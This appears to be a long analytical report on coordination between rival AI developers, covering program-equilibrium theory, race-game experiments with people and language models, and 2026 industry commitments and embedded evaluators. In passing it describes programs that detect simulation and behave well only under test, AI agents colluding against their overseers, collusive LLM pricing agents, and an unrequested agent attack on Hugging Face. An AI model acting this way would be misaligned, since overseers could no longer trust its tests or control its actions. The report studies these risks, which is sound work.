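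In the running example, joint restraint was already an equilibrium, but a developer needed enough confidence that its rival would restrain. If developers can read each other's policies perfectly, the matching program removes that need, which even perfect information about past conduct can't do. A developer that submits the program never restrains alone. It gets 4 if its rival has submitted the same program, and if the rival simply restrains or simply races, it gets what racing would have given it. The belief threshold therefore falls from 2/3 to zero, because submitting the program is worthwhile if there is any chance that the rival will do the same.

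The players could still end up in a different equilibrium, though, such as one where both submit programs that always race. Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for this game, like the ones for repeated games, and some of the outcomes it allows are lopsided. In the prisoner's dilemma, A could submit a program that restrains 60% of the time if B's program always restrains, and always races otherwise. A would average 4.4 and B only 2.4, but B would accept because it would get at most 2 by submitting any other program.

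Exact matching is also brittle. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that adding a comment to one copy makes the other defect. Two laboratories that separately wrote policies with the same meaning would race each other because the wording differed.

#### Restraint by proof

A more robust program would look at what the other program does. Bárász, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied one that cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects. No opponent can exploit it, because it never cooperates without such a proof.

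When two copies meet, each seems to be waiting for the other. But they do cooperate, thanks to a result in logic called Löb's theorem. It states that if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", the system can prove the statement itself. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) includes a short derivation for this program, which goes roughly as follows:

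1. Take the statement "both copies restrain".
2. If a proof of that statement exists, each copy will find it and restrain, so the statement will be true.
3. The system can prove step 2, because it follows from the code.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove that both copies restrain.
5. Each copy finds this proof and restrains.

A real program can't search for proofs forever. Critch showed that the argument still works when each program considers only proofs up to a length limit, if that limit is large enough. The two programs can have different limits, and differences in the spacing or wording of their code no longer matter.

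The outcome depends heavily on what a program does when it can prove nothing about its rival. Consider a trusting program, which restrains unless it can prove that its rival will race. Two copies of it both race, because the proof that they will race is self-fulfilling. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved, with a machine-checked proof, that when the trusting program meets one that demands proof of restraint, the demanding program races and the trusting one restrains, which is the worst possible result for the trusting one.

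The weakness of this approach is that people can prove very little about the systems developers actually build. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) notes that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network.

#### Restraint by simulation

Running an opponent's program is easier than proving things about it. The obvious approach is to write a program that runs its opponent and copies what it does, but two such programs would simulate each other forever. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this with a simple program that cooperates with some small probability, and otherwise simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

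Say the probability is 5%. When two copies meet, each starts a chain of simulations within simulations, averaging 20 runs. Eventually one run restrains outright, the run above it copies that, and the restraint passes up the chain. Oesterheld's program races 95% of the time against a program that always races. In the prisoner's dilemma, the racer averages 2.15, well short of the 4 it could have had. Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then repeats its opponent's last move. His later paper, *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), shows that his program also cooperates with the proof-based program, so developers wouldn't have to agree on a method.

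But long chains of simulations take time, as the blog post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* also notes, and the method breaks down with more than two players. If each program has to simulate two rivals, each run starts 1.9 new ones on average, which leads to more than 600 runs at the tenth level. The process reliably ends only if each program chooses restraint without running a simulation at least half the time, or at least three-quarters of the time with four rivals.

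Simulating one rival at random limits the number of simulations, but Cooper and colleagues show that it can leave a program unable to tell whom to punish. If A simulates B and sees it race, B may only have been responding to C. Public signals in repeated games raised the same difficulty. Cooper and colleagues solve it by giving all the programs one shared list of random numbers, which fixes in advance how deep the simulations go. The programs can then sustain nearly every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem, which they cannot do without the shared list.

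This approach also works only if the simulated program cannot detect that it is in a simulation. A racer that could detect this would show restraint in every simulation and race in the real game.

### Partial reading

Most developers would at best see part of a rival's policy. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022) studies the case where each player sees only a number measuring how different the two policies are. A sensible policy is to hold back when the number is below some threshold and race when it is above. This requires no proofs or simulations, but it fails if a policy can change in the way that matters without changing the number.

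Similarity can also matter when no player can read another's policy. A model deciding whether to race against a copy of itself might reason that the copy will probably make the same decision. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) formalises this by giving each player some probability that the others would join it in any change of plan. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a player that switches from restraint to racing gets 5 if the copy doesn't join in and 2 if it does, so restraint is at least as good once the probability of the copy joining in reaches one third. The paper also proves that some games have no stable outcome of this kind unless the probability of moving together is 0 or 1. Decision theorists dispute whether anyone should reason this way. The reasoning seems far more plausible for two copies of one model than for two companies, whose similarity is hard to judge.

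Duclaux and colleagues give a general condition under which partly reading a rival's program is useless. If each player can always swap its program for another that looks the same to its rival but acts however the player likes, the only stable outcomes are those of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that leaves only joint racing. In the running example, joint restraint and joint racing are both still stable, so restraint remains possible, but the developers need another reason to expect it from each other.

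They then varied how much information eight programs had about one another in a prisoner's dilemma. Each program received a signal about which of the eight it was facing, and the researchers measured the share of uncertainty that the signal removed. They also set how sure a program had to be before it cooperated. When programs had to be 50% sure, full cooperation became an equilibrium once signals based on behaviour removed 14% of the uncertainty. At 80%, the signals had to remove 48% of it, and at 100%, all of it. In simulations that favoured higher-scoring programs, every population above the level needed for this equilibrium ended in full cooperation, and none below it did.

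Eight hand-picked programs can't show where the critical level would lie for real AI systems, but the results suggest that cautious parties may need to see much of a rival's policy before partial reading helps them. Duclaux and colleagues see the cooperation as a problem, because AI agents assigned to check one another could use the same transparency to collude against the people overseeing them.

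### Language models in program games

Language models can now do some of the work of reading a policy. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, nearly all unfamiliar to non-specialists. The models had to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. Similarly, a developer wants to know whether a rival will hold back for as long as the developer does.

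OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 88% accuracy when the researchers had removed comments and revealing class names, and 84% when they had scrambled every name in the code. If its mistakes were equally common for both kinds of strategy, a pass would support restraint in the running example for priors of at least 0.21 at 88% accuracy and at least 0.27 at 84%. The models did worse on strategies that involved chance. Current models may well do better, since the ones tested are more than a year old, but nobody had written the strategies to fool a reader.

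The researchers also had a model, Kimi K2, write programs. In each of ten rounds, two agents submitted code after seeing what the other had submitted the round before. The researchers told some agents to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often and were the only ones to use feints with any frequency, but they did not do much better than their opponents. The honest agents lost only a moderate amount to both of the other kinds.

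Although the programs could read all of their opponent's code, they relied on it most in the first round. In later rounds they relied on it much less and responded mainly to what had already happened.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average scores to simulate which kinds of agent would spread. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population of honest agents and a population of deceptive ones were both stable, so the result depended on the starting mix of agents. In a more complicated game, where players collect coins on a grid, the plain score-maximisers took over. Readable code evidently doesn't guarantee restraint. The experiments also involved only two players at a time, and each could see all of the other's code.

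### Showing a policy voluntarily

If developer B is willing to restrain itself, it may prove this to developer A without waiting for an inspection. B should do so if the proof has no downside, because B gains from A's restraint. In that case, A should take B's silence as a sign that B intends to race.

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom worked out the general argument in separate 1981 papers, which *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Di Giovanni and Clifton, 2023) summarises. Suppose developers range from very willing to not at all willing, and each can prove where it stands. The most willing one discloses, because others would otherwise take it for average. That lowers the average among those still silent, so the next most willing discloses too, and so on down to the last. Economists call this process unraveling, and it means that the ability to prove where one stands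 can be enough to lead every developer to disclose.

Silence is weaker evidence of unwillingness if some developers have no way to prove their policy. Suppose A starts out 80% confident that B is willing, and every willing developer that can prove its policy does so. If only a quarter of developers have the means, a silent B is still 75% likely to be willing, and A can restrain itself. If three-quarters have the means, a silent B is only 50% likely to be willing, and A races. As methods of proof spread, a willing developer that still lacks them looks more suspicious through no fault of its own.

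Disclosure may also be too burdensome, or reveal something else. Di Giovanni and Clifton describe two countries close to war over territory. The second country may be strong or weak, and it has a vulnerable spot in one of two places. Inspectors who came to assess its army would also learn which place. Suppose the first country gains 1 from a surprise attack on the right place and loses 2 from an attack on the wrong one. Without inspectors, it would lose 0.5 on average by guessing, so it doesn't attack. With inspectors, it would know where to attack and gain 1. A strong country therefore keeps the inspectors out. If its opponent thinks it is unlikely enough to be strong, they go to war, even though proof of strength would have prevented it. A laboratory could be in the same position if proving that its computers were idle also exposed its research methods.

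Di Giovanni and Clifton's remedy is to make disclosure conditional. Each side uses a device, such as a program, that reveals that side's secrets only if the other side's device will do the same and then keep to an agreed course of action. Otherwise, it reveals nothing and responds with a punishment. The second country's device would thus let the inspectors in only if the first country's device had ruled out the surprise attack. Di Giovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can sustain any achievable outcome that leaves each side at least as well off as the punishment would, but they acknowledge that current systems can't make these commitments.

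Without such conditions, being able to disclose can hurt the party that holds the information. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies cases where that party would rather not reveal everything, because the other party would use the information to set terms that leave it no surplus. In some equilibria, the informed party ends up worse off than if it could prove nothing. A developer might reasonably fear this if regulators or stronger rivals would read what it disclosed.

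### Whether the policy on show is the one that acts

Companies already publish some of their policies. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of shops that promise to match any competitor's price. Economists showed in the 1980s that such clauses can make the monopoly price the best choice for every seller, so a published conditional policy can hold back competition without a secret agreement. In Filan's interview, Oesterheld adds that others can read a government's laws and constitution, and can question its employees or look them up online. But nobody can repeatedly test how a company's board would respond to a rival's pause.

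People can check an AI agent's policy by testing a copy of the agent. If its developer hands over a copy, a rival or an outside evaluator can run it in any situation they choose and repeat each test under identical conditions. As companies delegate more decisions to such agents, rivals may be able to check more of what those companies intend to do.

In Tennenholtz's game, the computer runs the same programs that the players have read. Nothing guarantees this outside the game. A company could show its rival one model and deploy another, retrain the model after the inspection, or let a manager overrule it. If there were a one in five chance of something like this, A would have to be 83% sure of the policy it had read. In the check with rates of 0.9 and 0.1, the prior it needs would rise from 0.18 to 0.36.

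Testing the right model can also mislead an inspector. Duclaux and colleagues point out that if a rival sees only how a program behaves on test inputs, the program can do anything on other inputs. Testing deters bad behaviour only if the real situation looks just like a test. They connect this with evaluation awareness, the tendency of some AI systems to recognise when someone is testing them.

How much this gap matters again depends on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer that has just passed an inspection gains by replacing the policy it showed, so A needs assurance that B can't do so. In the running example, a willing B that expects A to restrain has no reason to replace its policy. A then needs to know only that the policy was genuine when A read it and that B still expects A to restrain.

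## How people and language models behave in these games

The arguments so far assume that players respond to payoffs and their beliefs about their rivals roughly as the theory predicts. Two experiments published in 2026 tested this assumption in a game modelled on an AI race, the first with people and the second with language models.

### People in an AI race

For Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 340 people recruited online each played one race against an anonymous rival. Both players took the role of a company developing a technology, under these rules:

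1. In every round, both choose safe or unsafe development at the same time. Safe development moves a player one step forward, and unsafe development moves it one and a half.
2. Each round pays both players 1 point if both choose safe and 2 points if both choose unsafe. If only one chooses unsafe, it gets 2.4 and the other gets 0.6.
3. The race has a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after every later one, so it lasts nine rounds on average.
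4. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 points. Players who tie get 50 each.
5. A player who wins or ties may suffer a setback that wipes out all its points. The chance of this is a fixed maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player chose unsafe. A player who finishes behind can't suffer a setback.

The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. After each round, players saw each other's choice, points, risk and progress, so their information about their rival was accurate and only one round old.

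Suppose a player can only be safe throughout or unsafe throughout. Two safe players tie and get 50 + 9 = 59 points each on average. A lone unsafe player wins and gets 121.6 if it avoids a setback. Always-safe is therefore an equilibrium when 59 is at least 121.6 times the chance of avoiding a setback, which requires a maximum risk of at least 0.515. When both players are unsafe, each gets 68 if it avoids a setback, while a safe player facing an unsafe one gets 5.4. Always-unsafe is therefore an equilibrium up to a maximum risk of about 0.921. When the maximum risk is between 0.515 and 0.921, both are equilibria and the race is a coordination game.

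The same payoffs give the belief threshold in each group. The last column shows how often people chose unsafe from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe alone | Both unsafe | Safe alone | Belief threshold | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 | none | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 | 0.68 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 | 0.03 | 56% |

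People chose unsafe less often once the risk was high enough for restraint to be an equilibrium, but only by about eight percentage points. Behaviour hardly changed between the 60% and 90% groups, even though the belief threshold fell from 0.68 to 0.03. Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered that comparison and added the 10% group after seeing the first results. At a maximum risk of 90%, people still chose unsafe more than half the time, although a player choosing between the two fixed strategies should have stayed safe even if it thought its rival was 95% likely to race.

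The two-strategy theory may be too simple to be a fair test, because players could react to each other. Against a rival that always plays safe, a player can choose unsafe once and safe from then on. The player then wins by half a step with little risk of a setback. At a maximum risk of 90%, the player's expected score is about 97 points instead of 59, so always-safe is no longer an equilibrium.

Fernández Domingos and Han add two strategies that copy the rival's last move, one starting safe and the other starting unsafe. Among the four strategies, starting safe and then copying is the only equilibrium at 90%. At 10% and 60%, the equilibria consist of the two strategies that start unsafe. Even the safe copier is vulnerable, because the race may end before it can respond to an unsafe move. With the payoffs above, a player that stays safe until the fifth round, chooses unsafe once and then returns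 to safe expects about 61 points against it.

The researchers also simulated how the four strategies would spread if players tended to imitate whoever earned more. With strong imitation, the simulation predicted almost entirely unsafe play at 10% and 60%, and almost no unsafe play at 90%. People's choices were less extreme, and the simulation matched them best when imitation was much weaker and players experimented at random more often.

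The study's title refers to players taking more risks when they fell behind. This happened after rounds in which both players had chosen safe, when each step of lead lowered a player's odds of choosing unsafe by about a quarter. The result is barely statistically significant, and it stops being significant if the analysis leaves out each player's first choice. When a player had just chosen unsafe and its rival safe, a larger lead was instead associated with higher odds of choosing unsafe.

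The rival's last move was a better predictor. The odds that a player would choose unsafe more than doubled after the rival had done so. But this link also weakens considerably, to borderline significance, in the regression the researchers planned in advance, which accounts for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. The experiment therefore gives moderate support to the idea that visible racing provokes racing, and weaker support to the idea that falling behind does.

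### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven language models, with each model playing against a copy of itself. The prompt stated the maximum risk, the progress of the race and the previous round's choices. These are the shares of unsafe choices for people and for the five models with a full breakdown by risk:

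| Player | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (from round 2) | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

The other two models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, chose unsafe 22% and 33% of the time in the first five rounds. Opus 5 chose unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. Judging by its average, it probably held back most of the time at 60% risk too. If so, it was the only one of the seven models whose play changed sharply where restraint becomes possible under the two-strategy theory.

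People varied much more than any one model. Pham and colleagues grouped similar histories of play and found eleven common patterns, all of which occurred among people. Every Opus 5 history fell into one of two patterns, and 95% of GPT-5 nano's fell into three. GPT-5.4 nano had nearly the same average as people, but about half of its histories fitted none of the patterns.

A developer could therefore predict a rival's agent fairly well in this game if it knew which model the agent ran on, but could be badly mistaken if it guessed the wrong model. The rival's last move best predicted what people and Claude Sonnet 5 would do next, while GPT-5 nano's choices depended more on its position in the race.

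Only the two smallest OpenAI models played in larger groups. GPT-5 nano chose the unsafe option 16%, 27% and 22% of the time with three, four and five players, while GPT-5.4 nano chose it between 83% and 87% of the time. The payoffs also changed with the number of players, so these figures don't isolate the effect of having more rivals.

Small changes to the prompt could affect how models played more than the risk itself did. Pham and colleagues told some models that their company's executive was cautious and others that the executive was comfortable with risk. Going from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the rate of unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's own attitudes to risk, measured before the race, barely predicted how they played.

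It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. In a separate test, Qwen2.5-7B recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but it worked out how a move changed the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly 17% of the time. This shows that a model can make plausible choices in a game even when it often can't work out the effects of moves or the payoffs. It is weak evidence about Claude Opus 5, though, because Qwen2.5-7B is a small, older model and wasn't one of the seven.

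### How models use evidence about others

The players in those races always saw accurate reports. In *Be Careful Who You Trust*, Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when reports are false. Groups of up to five copies of one model played repeated stag hunts. In the main version, an agent that cooperated got 4 if at least three of the five cooperated and 0 otherwise, while the safe option always paid 2. If the others choose independently, an agent should therefore cooperate when it thinks each of them is at least 39% likely to cooperate.

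Agents chose in turn and saw the choices made before theirs. The simulator secretly reversed some agents' choices, both in the public record and in the outcome. With one agent in five reversed, enough agents originally chose to cooperate in 97% of rounds, compared with 78% when four were reversed. Actual success fell much further, from 97% to 12%, mostly because the simulator reversed the choices of agents that had tried to cooperate.

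The agents did respond to the record. Across the experiment, they were 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate when the record showed full cooperation than when it showed none. A simple rule that estimates the others' cooperation from their reports and compares it with the belief threshold matched 83% of choices. This behavior is consistent with belief-based restraint, though Liu and colleagues stress that it doesn't show the models actually form such beliefs. They also prompted the agents to "help the group coordinate on the best equilibrium", which may explain some of the agents' persistence.

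Language models may not act on the beliefs they state. Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, had three fairly small models play games with hidden information and separately asked them about the opponent's hidden state. The models' actions matched their stated beliefs only slightly more often than chance. The mismatch may be smaller elsewhere, because these were games of pure conflict and the questions about actions and beliefs described the opponent differently. Still, a rival that asks an AI agent whether it expects restraint can't assume the agent will act on its answer.

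Prompting can bring a model's actions closer to its beliefs. In a 2025 study by Elif Akata and colleagues, cited by Pham and colleagues, models could predict an opponent's pattern but did not immediately act on the prediction. The models coordinated better when the researchers asked them for the prediction first. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar weakness in a game where two players want to match but prefer different options. GPT-4 kept choosing its own preferred option, whereas people usually learned to take turns.

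Models differ more in their willingness to cooperate than in their ability to coordinate. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models in 38 games. Their scores in coordination games ranged only from 0.62 to 0.85, but their cooperation rates in prisoner's dilemmas and similar games ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Those two models faced different opponents, which makes the comparison less exact. But GPT-5 nano cooperated only 2% of the time right after an opponent cooperated, so the difference in opponents can't explain much of the gap.

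A model's past conduct sometimes failed to predict what it would do next. In games of ten rounds, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth round and never in the tenth, when its opponent could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. Newer versions also behaved differently from older ones. Cooperation fell from 50% to 1.5% across several generations of small OpenAI models, and rose from 8% to 57% across Google's Flash models. A company that trusts a rival's agent would need to check it again after every update.

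### Algorithms that keep prices high

Research on pricing gives the clearest evidence that software can sustain restraint when it cannot fully observe its rivals. In *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2021) placed programs in a market adapted from Green and Porter's cartel model. The programs used Q-learning, a method of learning through trial and error what each action is worth in each situation.

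Given enough time to learn, the programs kept prices high, though nobody had told them to collude and they couldn't communicate. The threat of price wars deterred undercutting. Low prices set off these wars, which were harsh at first and then faded. As in Green and Porter's theory, weak demand could start a price war even when no program had deviated, but these false alarms didn't end restraint permanently.

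*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) points out that such programs often need long training and that competitors may be able to exploit them. Language models don't need this long training because they can follow ordinary instructions in many markets. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) tested nine language models in simulated markets with two and three firms and found that some kept prices above the competitive level.

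In these markets, the sellers' restraint harms their customers. Whether coordination is good for outsiders depends on what the parties hold back. If AI developers hold back a dangerous system, the public may be safer, but if they hold back price cuts or useful products, the public is worse off. Affonso argues that tests of AI agents should measure whether they cooperate and build trust, as well as how capable they are. That seems sensible for an agent that negotiates on a customer's behalf, but an agent that scores well might also be good at colluding with other sellers.

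### From experiments to companies and deployed agents

In the race experiment with human players, the 100-point prize was worth £2, and nobody could earn more than £5 on top of a fixed £2. Players therefore lost little money by ignoring the difference between a 60% and a 90% risk, whereas a company might spend months studying it. But a company would also face investors, staff and governments, and larger stakes could make it more afraid of falling behind.

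The risk in that experiment was also private, in that a player's unsafe choices never put its rival's points at risk. Only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback. In a race towards a shared disaster, a developer that holds back can still be harmed by the other's racing. The experiment is therefore better evidence about firms that might ruin themselves by rushing than about firms that might ruin everyone.

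Coordination should be easier in these games than between rival companies. All the players knew the payoffs exactly, which removes one of the main doubts that real developers have about one another. Playing against copies removes another, because two copies of a model are likely to interpret a situation the same way.

Training data create a further problem, because models have probably read a great deal about the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma, and Liu and colleagues' prompt even named the game. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) found that language models did about as well in a repeated prisoner's dilemma as the best-known of 240 classical strategies. A model might do this by recalling advice about the game, and it might not apply that advice in a negotiation over computing power that nobody had labelled a dilemma.

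These experiments are more informative about deployed agents than about the companies that build them, because a deployed agent may run on the same model that researchers tested. But the agent's owner writes its prompt, and in the AI race game, one sentence about an executive's taste for risk could turn a mostly safe player into a mostly unsafe one. To predict an agent's behavior, a rival would therefore have to know its instructions as well as its model.

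## What AI developers could learn about one another in 2026

A developer can test a rival's AI model and read its instructions to help predict how the rival's agent will behave. In 2026, developers had to predict the rival's own behavior mostly from what its leaders announced. These announcements became more specific during the year, and from October a few outsiders could check some of them from inside the companies. But they mainly checked how carefully the companies worked, so rivals could learn little from the checks about how fast those companies were progressing.

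### Commitments, conditions and agreement

In February, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will handle increasingly dangerous models. It had previously pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. This was discouraging for close rivals, because a company with a long lead can often pause whatever the others do, but in a close race each company needs the other to hold back too. Rivals also cannot tell from the condition whether Anthropic would prefer to pause if a close rival paused first, as in a stag hunt, or to press ahead, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

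In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request for the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and senior staff at Google. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms".

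A public list of names creates common knowledge better than private conversations can, but the signatories made only a worry and a request common knowledge. They declared that every company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and Leo Gao of OpenAI added in a personal comment that no individual actor was willing to stop unilaterally. A developer could read this and become more confident that its rivals wanted joint restraint, but remain just as confident that they would race until somebody arranged it.

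On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. By pacing he did not mean a halt. He meant that companies should take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators should confirm this. His plan has three steps:

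1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators, whatever its rivals did. Altman called the idea great and said OpenAI would follow suit, according to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. Both companies made unilateral commitments to openness, but not to any particular speed. Altman did agree that progress should be slower than it otherwise could be, and Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that Musk and Hassabis also expressed support. Agreement of this kind is close to what game theorists call cheap talk, meaning statements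 that don't bind the speaker.

A conditional commitment would be a promise to slow down by a stated amount if named rivals did the same. This form of commitment best suits a coordination game. A willing developer risks little by making such a promise, provided it can tell whether the others have met the condition. When Amodei called for limits that companies would adopt together, he was inviting them to exchange such promises.

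In November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The laws would cover risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing in general. He reported that Anthropic had voluntarily taken first steps towards following this framework. He still considered a pause infeasible and undesirable, but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Rivals can't check this promise because it depends on what Anthropic believes.

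Amodei also described a way to spread good practice without an agreement. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. Pressure from recruits makes safety more rewarding for each company separately, so it would work even in a prisoner's dilemma. But a company can adopt a rival's safety practices without slowing down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to lead by example, and so induces others to race. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field.

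### Evaluators inside the companies

Earlier in the year, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their risks, collected confidential evidence from developers for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and shared non-public information about how it used AI and how fast it was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public details could appear in the public report. METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically instead of waiting for product launches, so it can cover models that rivals have never seen.

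Anthropic went further on 15 October, when it gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The access excluded customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR may publicly question these without revealing the redacted content.

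Other evaluators had less freedom. Those in Anthropic's lowest tier of access carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started at that tier by reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Days before the announcement, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets.

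OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Their tasks, as described by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, differ considerably:

- Apollo Research has a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. It will examine whether training rewarded models for covertly working against their developers, whether they do so in tests or in internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports.
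- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It also has a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitoring.
- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment evaluations.

Critics soon compared these terms with the employee-like access that Altman had promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, complained that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo to protect its intellectual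 property and choose which staff Apollo speaks to. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed.

Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on assurance, replied that the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. A spokesperson, Gaby Raila, said that no standards yet existed for embedded evaluations and that OpenAI expected to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Mowshowitz was glad the assessments were happening at all but concluded that they didn't meet Altman's pledge.

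The critics are right about the pledge, at least for this first phase. Altman's promise was public and specific enough to check, and two months later OpenAI had kept only part of it. A rival would reasonably take that into account when deciding how far to believe OpenAI's next promise, perhaps one about speed.

### What reaches a rival

An evaluator inside one company informs the others only through what it publishes. METR's team at Anthropic works in isolation even from METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic treats details of its training and computing power as trade secrets, and it withholds model architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors. These precautions against leaks are sensible, but to judge whether Anthropic had slowed down, a rival would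 most need to know about its training and computing power.

METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it would be well placed to mediate between them. In one version of the electronic mail game, two developers could coordinate because a mediator informed both in the same way. METR could announce to everyone at the same moment whether both companies were keeping to a limit, without disclosing anything else about either. That isn't among its announced tasks, and the companies have not agreed on a limit for it to check.

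The rules on publication also affect what rivals can infer when a report omits something. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Rivals learn more from a disclosed refusal than from an omission they don't know about, but the refusal is still weak evidence of trouble, because a company with nothing to hide might also refuse in order to protect a trade secret.

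Even with generous access, investigators can have more material than they can read themselves. After the July attack, two METR employees and another researcher investigated OpenAI on site for a total of six days. They had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers.

Some evidence becomes public without a company's consent. In November, California sued OpenAI. ITPro reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. These are a plaintiff's allegations, but OpenAI didn't choose which incidents to include.

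### The White House Accord

On 29 September, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the one-page document can't be enforced in court. Each company is to have internal controls on its models, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee all of this. Microsoft's chief executive attended but didn't sign.

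Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord does not set up a common auditor or specify a single testing method. Two companies could therefore comply and still produce results that nobody can compare. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to develop standards, and they could use those meetings to settle on common measures.

On 3 December, officials and the companies set deadlines (CNA, 2026). By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for its internal controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls in place and will aim for its board committee to have met.

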